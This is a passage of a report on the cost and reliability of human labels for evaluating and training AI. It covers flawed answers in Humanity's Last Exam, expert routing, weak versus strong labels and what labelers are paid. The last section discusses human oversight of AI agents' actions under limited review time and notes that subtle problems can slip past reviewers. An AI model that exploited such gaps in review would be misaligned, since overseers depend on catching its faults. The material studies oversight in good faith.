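Writing questions to defeat the models may also have introduced errors. An author whose question was too easy could revise it until the models failed, and confusing wording could make them fail just as well as harder science could. FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, blames this incentive for many of the errors it found. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objects that people have only ever made five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid rather than a gas, and that published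 tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Targeted feedback selects errors in the same way when it picks examples on which a model disagrees with the existing label. Suppose 95% of the labels in a dataset are right, and a model agrees with 90% of the right labels and none of the wrong ones. About a third of the disagreements will then be wrong labels. This helps a developer who wants to find bad labels, since people can fix all of them by checking less than 15% of the data. But it misleads a developer who treats the old labels as correct, because a rater who answered every selected example correctly would score only 66% against them. Choosing examples by the model's confidence alone doesn't have this effect, because it ignores the labels, although hard questions may have more wrong labels to begin with.

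*Jais 3* used the selection deliberately. It ran its strongest comparison models on 15 sets of test questions, and auditors reviewed every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% on a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% on a medical one. Nobody reviewed the questions on which every model matched the official answer, so any wrong official answer that all the models shared stayed in.

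### What counts as a wrong answer

In 2025, FutureHouse audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

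The exam's organizers had run their own audits before its release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the organizers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organizers removed or revised questions with similar problems, then audited a second sample. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final set. Each sample had 200 questions according to the article in *Nature* and 300 according to the earlier paper, so the estimate has a margin of error of four or five points.

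After FutureHouse published its result, the organizers checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and got about 18%. They also recalculated the figure without requiring reviewers to agree.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicts it | 29% |
| Organizers | All subjects | Experts dispute it after discussion | 15.4% |
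| Organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts dispute it after several reviews | 18% |
| Organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disputes it | 25% |

If a single objection is enough to count an answer as wrong, the organizers' figure comes to just below FutureHouse's range. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how each side settled disagreements, though the two sets of questions also differed.

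Phan and colleagues have good reasons for wanting several reviewers and a reply from the question's author. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some questions draw on the author's own experiments, which a literature search may not find. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for proof that it was true.

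But the author and the organizers have an interest in keeping a question, and an author who knows a narrow subject best may win an argument without being right. The exam's rules also call for unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept, so a question breaks those rules if well-informed experts still disagree about its answer, even if the answer is correct. The 18% is probably closer to the share of answers that are wrong, and the higher figures are probably closer to the share of questions that are unsafe to grade a model on.

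AI tools can miss an error if they rely on the same bad source as the question's author. One question asks how long a single-dose glass ampule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in sterile conditions. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials and requiring staff to use ampules immediately. Misleading slides on the California pharmacy board's website may explain the mistake. FutureHouse noticed that AI research tools often find the same slides and give the same wrong answer, so an audit that relied only on such tools could have approved it.

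### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, published in February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues tried to check all 2,500 questions instead of a sample. The team works at Alibaba, and some members develop the company's Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the official answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official one. Alibaba's experts weighed this evidence and approved a question only if they saw no problem with it or its answer.

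The second stage dealt with questions that seemed fixable. Two independent teams of specialists each proposed a correction, and models could be used to generate others. Alibaba's experts then chose among the proposals or combined them, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test.

One faulty question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model by letting a second model draft the text. The main model accepts each drafted word with a probability of at most 1, which depends on how likely each model considers the word:

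chance of acceptance = min(1, *P*(main model) / *P*(draft model))

The question was how often the main model accepts a word when the same model plays both roles. Both roles then give the word the same probability, so the answer is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because rounding in computer chips can make the two calculations differ slightly. The question's author mistook a detail of the hardware for a property of the method.

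One version of the study lists 641 questions as verified and 1,170 as revised, while another lists 668 and 1,143. Both list 689 questions, or 28%, as uncertain. The revised questions include some where only the explanation needed fixing, so their number is not a count of wrong answers.

The team marked 689 questions as uncertain because experts disagreed, the question depended on unusual assumptions, or the team lacked the right specialist, so these questions are not necessarily faulty. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the team judged 37% of the official answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. For those in physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide whether about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were right. The team mostly repaired questions in subjects where other people can reproduce an answer, so the exam's quality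 in the other subjects remains largely unknown.

The corrections raised the scores of all seven models in the main comparison. The table shows results for four of these models on questions without images. The "changed questions" are those where the team altered the question or the official answer.

| Accuracy | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
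|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The ranking of the seven models stayed the same, but some gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. For most models, the gain on all questions was about 26% of the gain on the changed ones. This implies that the team changed the question or the official answer for about a quarter of the text-only exam, though some changes only fixed notation.

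All seven models did better on the changed questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. This is expected, because the exam was built from questions that models had failed. A sound question had to be hard to be included, but an easy one could be included if its listed answer was wrong. Once the team corrected that answer, models could get the question right.

The models' role in the audit offers another explanation. Questions were flagged partly because models disagreed with the official answers, so the flagged questions were bound to include many on which models had scored badly. The experts who wrote the corrections could also see the models' answers. If those experts leaned toward the models in doubtful cases, the corrected exam would overstate how much models know. Microsoft's targeted feedback study had a similar problem when it edited human labels to match a reward model. Here human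 experts made the final decisions, which reduces the risk, but Zhai and colleagues don't report a comparison with experts who never saw the models' answers.

Wrong official answers also limit how high an accurate model can score. If 15.4% of them are wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%. The exam's organizers have announced an updated version, HLE-Rolling, partly to prepare for models reaching this limit. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the original exam among its older tests and used a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

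### Letting specialists rule answers out

Some questions need more knowledge than any one specialist has. A chemist can say whether oganesson is a noble gas, but a geochemist may be needed to say whether a few atoms made in a laboratory count as part of the Earth. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field.

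Their method applies to multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different specialty. For example, a cardiologist may not know which of four diseases a patient has, but can say that it isn't the heart disease. For each question, the developer picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that person's field. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" only rules out one option, which researchers call a complementary label.

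A developer can estimate a model's accuracy even from the "no" labels alone. Let there be *K* options, and let *A* be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it picks that option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. The share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

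*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The estimate is right on average if the specialists make no mistakes.

A "no" gives the developer less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* "no" labels, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 labels with four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, and 71 with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

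Random assignment also produces some "yes" answers, about one in every *K* questions. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. By their formulas, 100 yes-or-no answers are worth about 44 full labels in the four-option example, but only about eight in the 16-option one.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of results from two small OpenAI models. In four of them, the combined estimate was within a point of the accuracy measured with all the full labels. It was 5.6 points too high on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, where the estimate from a sample of 120 full labels alone was 4.7 points too high. On a set of 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate from "no" labels alone had a standard error of 16 points. Enlarging the set to 3,269 reports reduced the error to about six points,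 and adding the full labels reduced it to under three.

They also used the estimates to improve AI systems. Two automated search programs tried many ways of organizing calls to a language model and used the "no" labels to score each design. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. But the researchers scored designs in two ways and reported whichever did better, which favors their method somewhat.

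Yin and colleagues used no specialists in these tests. They generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the known correct ones, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliably experts rule things out. Suppose each specialist fails to recognize one in five of the cases that belong to their own field. For every 100 four-option questions, they would give 20 correct "yes" answers, 75 correct "no" answers and five wrong "no" answers. If a model is right 70% of the time, those five errors would lower the accuracy estimated from the "no" labels to 59%, because the specialists would have ruled out some of the model's correct answers. The researchers note that others have developed versions of the method for noisy or biased "no" labels, but they did not test them.

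The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options that divide neatly between fields. About three-quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are short-answer and have no such list. The researchers suggest that some open problems can be put in this form, such as a software fault where each engineering team can say whether its own component caused it.

Random assignment wastes labels when a developer wants targeted feedback on a single model. The developer could instead send each answer to a specialist in its field. If the model diagnoses a heart disease, a cardiologist's "yes" or "no" settles whether the model is right, so a single reply gives as much information about the model's accuracy as a full label. Random assignment makes more sense when the same labels will be used for many models, as in the search for better designs. In both cases, a "no" doesn't supply the correct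 answer, and with four options, finding it could take up to two more specialists.

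## Paying for experts on a fixed labeling budget

Specialists charge more than lay raters, so most developers can afford them for only some of their examples. Specialist labels help most on examples that lay raters would get wrong and specialists would get right. A developer therefore has to predict the lay raters' mistakes before paying specialists to correct them.

### Sending the hardest medical abstracts to experts

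In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), Yang, Tar and colleagues tried this with clinical trial abstracts. Annotators highlighted the words describing a trial's participants, treatments and outcomes, so that a model could learn to find the same information in new abstracts. Crowd workers had already labeled 4,741 training abstracts, and three medical experts had labeled 191 test abstracts.

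The researchers scored each sentence's difficulty by how much the crowd's highlights differed from a better set. They used experts' highlights for the test abstracts and a model's for the training abstracts, which experts hadn't highlighted. They trained the model on nine-tenths of the crowd-labeled abstracts, had it highlight the other tenth, and repeated this with each tenth. On the test abstracts, the correlation between the expert-based and model-based scores was between 0.57 and 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). They then trained a neural network to predict the scores from a sentence's wording, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62.

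Disagreement among the crowd workers would have been a simpler sign of difficulty, but it correlated with the scores at only about 0.3. Workers may agree perfectly because they all skipped a drug name they didn't recognize.

To test the scores, the researchers hired five people with advanced medical training through Upwork. These experts relabeled the treatments in the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and in 1,000 random ones. The work cost $3,000, or less than $2 per abstract. The researchers trained a model on each set of labels and compared each model's highlights with those of the test experts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the relevant text and highlights little else.

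| Abstracts used for training | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 difficult | 58.5 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 random | 60.5 | 67.0 | 6.5 |

Experts' labels were better on both sets, and their advantage was larger on the difficult abstracts. Crowd workers mostly erred by leaving things out. On the difficult abstracts, the model trained on crowd labels found 45% of the relevant text, against 65% for the one trained on expert labels, though the text it highlighted was correct more often (84% against 68%). Yang and colleagues suspect that crowd workers missed treatments because they lacked medical knowledge. Part of the experts' advantage may also come from habits they shared with the experts who labeled the test set, such as how much of a phrase to highlight.

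The researchers then simulated routing. They used expert labels where they had them and crowd labels for the rest of the training set.

| Labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowd only | 65.3 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts | 68.3 |
| Experts on 1,000 difficult abstracts | 70.3 |
| Experts on both sets | 70.6 |

Expert labels on the difficult abstracts improved results by 5.1 points, compared with 3.1 for labels on random ones. Adding the random set to the difficult one meant labeling about 750 more abstracts and gained only another 0.3 points. Sending experts the 600 hardest abstracts worked about as well as sending them 1,000 at random, a saving of about 40%.

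Choosing examples where a model disagreed with the labels was useful here because experts replaced those labels. The same method left many wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

The researchers also tried a free alternative. They kept all the crowd labels but made the most difficult sentences count for less in training, down to half the normal weight. This raised the score from 65.3 to 68.8, more than two-thirds of the gain from expert labels on the difficult abstracts. A developer who already has crowd labels could try this before hiring experts.

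Some earlier medical studies found no clear advantage for experts. Yang and colleagues point out that the "experts" were medical students and the tasks were probably easier.

### Learning where the cheap labeler goes wrong

A difficulty score is an indirect guide to whom to ask. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) develops a theory for a more direct approach, which is to predict where a cheaper labeler and an expert would disagree. In its example, medical images can be labeled by a physician or, for less money, by a medical resident who is sometimes wrong. A program called a difference classifier learns to predict which images the two would label differently. The physician labels those images, and the resident labels the rest.

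The obvious version of this plan has a flaw. Whenever the difference classifier misses a real difference, the resident's wrong label goes into the training data, and nobody checks it. Suppose there are 1,000 images and the resident would mislabel 200 of them. The developer can set the difference classifier to be lenient or strict:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's mistakes sent to the physician | 180 | 198 |
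| Other images sent to the physician | 100 | 400 |
| Physician labels to pay for | 280 | 598 |
| Wrong labels left in the data | 20 | 2 |

The model will learn the resident's mistake even from 20 wrong labels in 1,000 if they are all on images of the same unusual tumor. Collecting ten times as many images wouldn't help, because the resident would mislabel 200 of them in the same way.

Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore put a strict limit on missed differences, and only then try to send as few images as possible to the physician. Their procedure runs in rounds:

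1. It keeps every candidate model that still fits the labels well. Where all the candidates agree on an image, it accepts their answer without asking anyone.
2. It takes a random sample of the images on which they disagree, buys labels from both the physician and the resident, and trains the difference classifier on the results.
3. It labels more of the disputed images, asking the physician where it predicts a difference and the resident elsewhere.
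4. It drops the candidates that now fit poorly and starts again with a smaller tolerance for error.

In the second step, the developer pays twice for each image, but this cost matters less as the accuracy target rises. Let ν be the error rate of the best available model and ε the extra error that the developer will accept. When ε is small, the number of physician labels needed for the main model grows with (ν/ε)², but the number needed for the difference classifier grows only with ν/ε. Halving ε multiplies the first number by four and the second by two.

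How much the developer saves depends on the resident. In the worst case, the procedure needs about as many physician labels as it would without the resident. Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider a resident who is reliable on clear images but unreliable on borderline ones. The developer then saves money in the early rounds, but in the later rounds only borderline images remain, and the procedure sends nearly all of them to the physician. They suggest dropping the resident at that point.

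Targeted feedback tends to start with borderline cases, because they make up most of the low-confidence examples. If lay raters are unreliable on all of these cases, using their labels saves no money. Lay raters can still save money if their mistakes are predictable, for example if they can answer questions that a web search would settle but not questions that need training in physics.

In the theory, the physician's label is correct by definition. If the physician is wrong, the procedure will reproduce the error, and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam show how often that could happen on very hard questions.

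### Many weak labels or a few good ones

A developer can also buy both kinds of label and train the model on the mixture. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured which mixture works best at different budgets. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as science and everyday situations. In the basic method, the model trained first on weak labels, which were often wrong, and then on good labels, taken from the datasets' official answers.

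Mallen and Belrose trained a much smaller model, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, on 8,000 correctly labeled examples and used its answers, rather than people's, as the weak labels. They priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. These dollars are a made-up currency, since a real expert label on a hard task can cost hundreds of dollars. A budget of $257 is enough to buy 257 good labels.

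| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy, basic method | With two examples in the prompt | With good labels on uncertain examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

(The second column applies to the basic method. Results are averages over three datasets.)

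Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. A developer with very little money should buy only weak labels, because the few good ones it could afford can't teach the model the task. With plenty of money, it should buy only good labels, and in between, a mixture works best. At $257, nine out of ten labels should be weak, but a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one, so the money divides about equally between the two kinds. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money should go to weak labels.

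The explanation is that weak labels help less after a while. At first they push the model in the right direction, since they are right more often than not. Once the model has seen enough of them, another adds little, and the money is better spent on a good label. When a better model produced the weak labels, there was less reason to use a mixture, because the weak labels did well alone.

Showing the model two labeled questions before the one it had to answer, in both training and testing, improved accuracy by up to five points without increasing the budget. Whether those two labels were weak or good made little difference, which fits Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that even examples with random labels help.

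The last column of the table shows the results of a form of targeted feedback. After training on weak labels, the researchers bought good labels for the examples on which the model was least certain. This gained two points at $257 and nothing at the other budgets, although every good label was correct by assumption. The method also requires the developer to stop halfway through training and wait for people to label the chosen examples.

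Larger models needed fewer good labels. On questions from the MMLU exam, 256 to 1,024 good labels drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts. Other differences between the models and the training services may explain part of this gap. If the pattern holds, developers of large models should buy fewer labels and spend more on each.

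This advice applies to tasks the model has already mostly mastered. A few dozen labels can show a model that the task is to give true answers, but they can't teach it a subject it has learned nothing about.

The right price for a weak label also depends on how accurate it is. If a labeler's mistakes on two-choice questions fall at random and *p* is the labeler's accuracy, then roughly

1 / (2*p* − 1)²

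weak labels carry as much information as one correct label. That comes to 1.6 labels at 90% accuracy, about six at 70% and 25 at 60%. At a tenth of the price, a 70% label is a good buy and a 60% label is a bad one. At 50%, no number of labels is enough. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, a single unassisted lay rater was right 67% of the time on the AI's uncertain sentences, so about eight such ratings would equal one perfect label.

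But the rule assumes that mistakes are random, and a shared misconception doesn't average out. The small model's mistakes were probably not random either, which would explain why its labels stopped helping.

Yang and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that the case for a mixture also applies to human labelers. Their model scored 65.3 with crowd labels on every abstract and 66.7 with expert labels on only the 1,000 difficult ones. Combining the expert labels with crowd labels on the remaining abstracts gave 70.3. The crowd's highlights still helped because they were mostly correct, though incomplete. Lay labels that are wrong more often than right would train a model toward wrong answers from the start.

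### What labelers earn and how long they take

The price ratio of ten to one was an assumption, and real ratios vary widely. In two projects from 2026, expertise only doubled or tripled the hourly price. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, paid undergraduates $5 an hour, crowd workers with science degrees $10 and doctoral students $15. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, paid undergraduates $7 an hour and people with master's degrees in law $15.

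AI companies in the United States pay much more for some specialists. Recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, the site that supplied many of the lay raters in the studies above.

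Rates this high are unusual. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reported a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Rates for the same kind of expertise can vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are advertised rates, and people may earn less.

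The time a judgment takes varies even more than the hourly rate. Some expert checks are quick. LexPilot's two legal experts each checked 800 short consultations in 15 hours, deciding only whether the client had left out important facts. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of questions on Korean law, legal experts revised or graded 80 answers in about two and a half hours for $75.

Small labeling costs can add up to a large total. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes a project where panels of paid annotators rated answers in Russian on many separate criteria. The 467,751 ratings took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, an average of $10.73 an hour.

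Judging professional work takes far longer. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals compared AI models' work with that of human experts on tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For *ProfBench* (2025), professionals wrote a task in their own field, drew up 15 to 60 criteria for a good answer and scored three AI answers against them, which took 10 to 20 hours per task.

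| Work | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a legal consultation for missing facts (*LexPilot*) | about 1 minute | $0.28 |
| Rating a Russian answer on one criterion (*Eye of Judgement*) | about 3 minutes | $0.56 |
| Revising or grading an answer on Korean law (*KoBLEX*) | about 2 minutes | $0.94 |
| Comparing two pieces of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | over 1 hour | over $50* |
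| Writing a professional task and scoring three answers (*ProfBench*) | 10–20 hours | $500–1,000* |

*These estimates use the median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The two projects did not publish their hourly rates, but both say they paid well.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for every AI model they tested. If experts made each comparison separately, this would cost about $100,000 per model at $50 an hour. The researchers also trained an AI grader as a cheaper alternative. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The researchers don't consider it a full substitute for experts. The disagreement among experts means that paying for an hour of a professional's time doesn't guarantee a label that another professional would accept, although some of it was probably about taste, since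 the experts judged style and layout as well as accuracy.

### The price of one correction

Developers pay for labels, but what they want is corrected mistakes. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives enough detail to work out what a correction cost. About 5.5 lay raters judged each of the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure, at an average speed of 25.2 ratings an hour:

280 × 5.5 / 25.2 = 61 hours

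In about 60 hours of rating, the raters' majority votes produced about 30 more right answers than the AI had given, so each net correction took about two hours. By the same calculation, rating all 1,918 sentences took about 420 hours. The other 360 hours were spent on sentences where the lay raters were less accurate than the AI.

However, a developer couldn't have skipped all of those hours, because Jain and colleagues needed ratings from the whole range of confidence to find out where people did better than the AI. A new project would need at least a sample of such ratings, much as Zhang and Chaudhuri's procedure has to buy some labels twice. The 61 hours also leave out nearly half of the ratings collected, which the researchers discarded to keep fast raters from counting too much.

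The assumed speed may also be too high. Raters in the later experiments completed only 13 to 15 ratings an hour, possibly because most of them had to read the AI's output as well. At the second wave's average of 14.2 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences would take 108 hours, or 3.6 hours per correction.

The routing formula can give the price of a correction. If *h* is the labelers' accuracy on the routed examples and *a* is the AI's, then

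cost per net correction = hourly pay × hours per example / (*h* − *a*)

Jain and colleagues don't report what they paid. At the $10 an hour that crowd workers earned for *SafeTutors*, each correction would cost $10 × 0.218 / 0.108, or about $20. Xu and colleagues paid their lay raters £15 an hour, which would roughly double the cost per correction.

The table compares this with the later run in which lay raters saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence. It also includes a hypothetical specialist who takes ten minutes per sentence, charges $50 an hour and is right 95% of the time.

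| Who labels the 280 sentences | Hours | Total cost | Net corrections | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters, no assistance | 61 | $610 | 30 | $20 |
| Lay raters with evidence | 104 | $1,040 | 67 | $15 |
| Specialist (invented) | 47 | $2,330 | 97 | $24 |

The raters with evidence were slower but so much more accurate that each correction cost less. However, many of them had practiced on the task before, and the cost per correction leaves out the cost of building the assistant. The specialist costs five times as much per hour, but only slightly more per correction than unassisted lay raters. Moving from assisted lay raters to the specialist would fix about 30 more mistakes for about $1,290, or roughly $44 each.

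The best choice therefore depends on the budget, as it did in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. A developer with $1,000 should use lay raters here. One with $2,500 could have the specialist label everything, or start with lay raters and pay the specialist only for the sentences they disagree on. The second plan would miss sentences that the lay raters all got wrong in the same way.

Bonuses for the same lay raters would have been a worse use of the money, since they did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

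The formula also shows when paying lay raters is pointless. As *h* − *a* shrinks, each correction costs more. With the same raters at $10 an hour, a correction would cost about $44 if they were five percentage points more accurate than the AI, and $218 if they were one point more accurate. In the nine-dataset study, lay raters' majority votes were less accurate than the AI on its uncertain questions, so no amount of spending on them would have bought a net correction.

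On harder subjects, specialists may be the only option, and each correction becomes expensive. Suppose a specialist charges $150 an hour, needs an hour per question and is 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Each net correction then costs $750, and a thousand cost $750,000.

### Whether oversight is mainly a question of cost

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that researchers should think about supervising AI mostly as a question of how to allocate limited human time. An AI may take so many actions that people can't study them all closely, even though they could understand any one of them given enough time. Shlegeris thinks this situation is more important in practice than the one people often picture, in which an AI is so advanced that nobody could understand what it is doing. The developer has to decide how much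 human time each action gets, and that decision determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch.

AI agents might make 10,000 changes a day to a company's software. If a careful review takes an engineer four hours, reviewing every change would take 5,000 engineers working eight-hour days and cost $4.8 million a day at $120 an hour. An engineer could understand any one of these changes, but the company can't afford careful reviews of most of them. Better oversight methods would help by letting an engineer reach the same verdict in ten minutes.

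Shlegeris further concludes that if powerful models learn more from each label, developers may do best with far fewer labels that each cost far more than today's. Shlegeris called for research on this trade-off, and Mallen and Belrose ran an experiment on it three months later. Shlegeris also concludes that reviews have to arrive in time, because agents that wait for a verdict on a risky action become less useful and training works worse when labels come late. Hiring more reviewers lets a company check more actions at once but doesn't shorten a four-hour review.

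This view fits the medical abstracts and the fact-checking study well. In both cases, someone could supply a better label, and paying for medical training, more votes or more practice produced one.

The main objection is that some tasks have no competent labeler at any price. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to evaluate even with a project's whole budget, and says it makes no difference whether people call that a problem of cost or of understanding. Shlegeris expects such actions to be rare among the first very powerful models, which may not be much smarter than people. A commenter on the essay raises obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning that contain a mistake nobody can find efficiently. A reviewer can check individual steps for any amount of time and still not know whether the conclusion is true.

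The studies of non-experts support the objection less than they seem to. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for answers on law, surgery and Lojban that were no better than the model's, but a developer could have hired lawyers and surgeons, who have the expertise those labelers lacked. Time and expertise are not interchangeable in a labeling budget, because an hour of a specialist's time may settle a question that a hundred hours of lay research would not.

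Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence for the objection. Its expert reviewers disagreed about some answers, and Alibaba's auditors left many questions unresolved, partly because they lacked the right specialists. More money might have helped find some of those specialists, but where the field has no settled answer, it would have helped only by paying for a new experiment.

The cost view is therefore right about tasks on which accuracy rises with spending. A developer can check whether a task is of this kind by giving a few dozen examples to better-qualified people and seeing whether they correct the AI. The check requires reliable answers to compare against. If nobody can supply them, the developer can't measure *h*, and so can't tell whether spending more would add corrections or mistakes.
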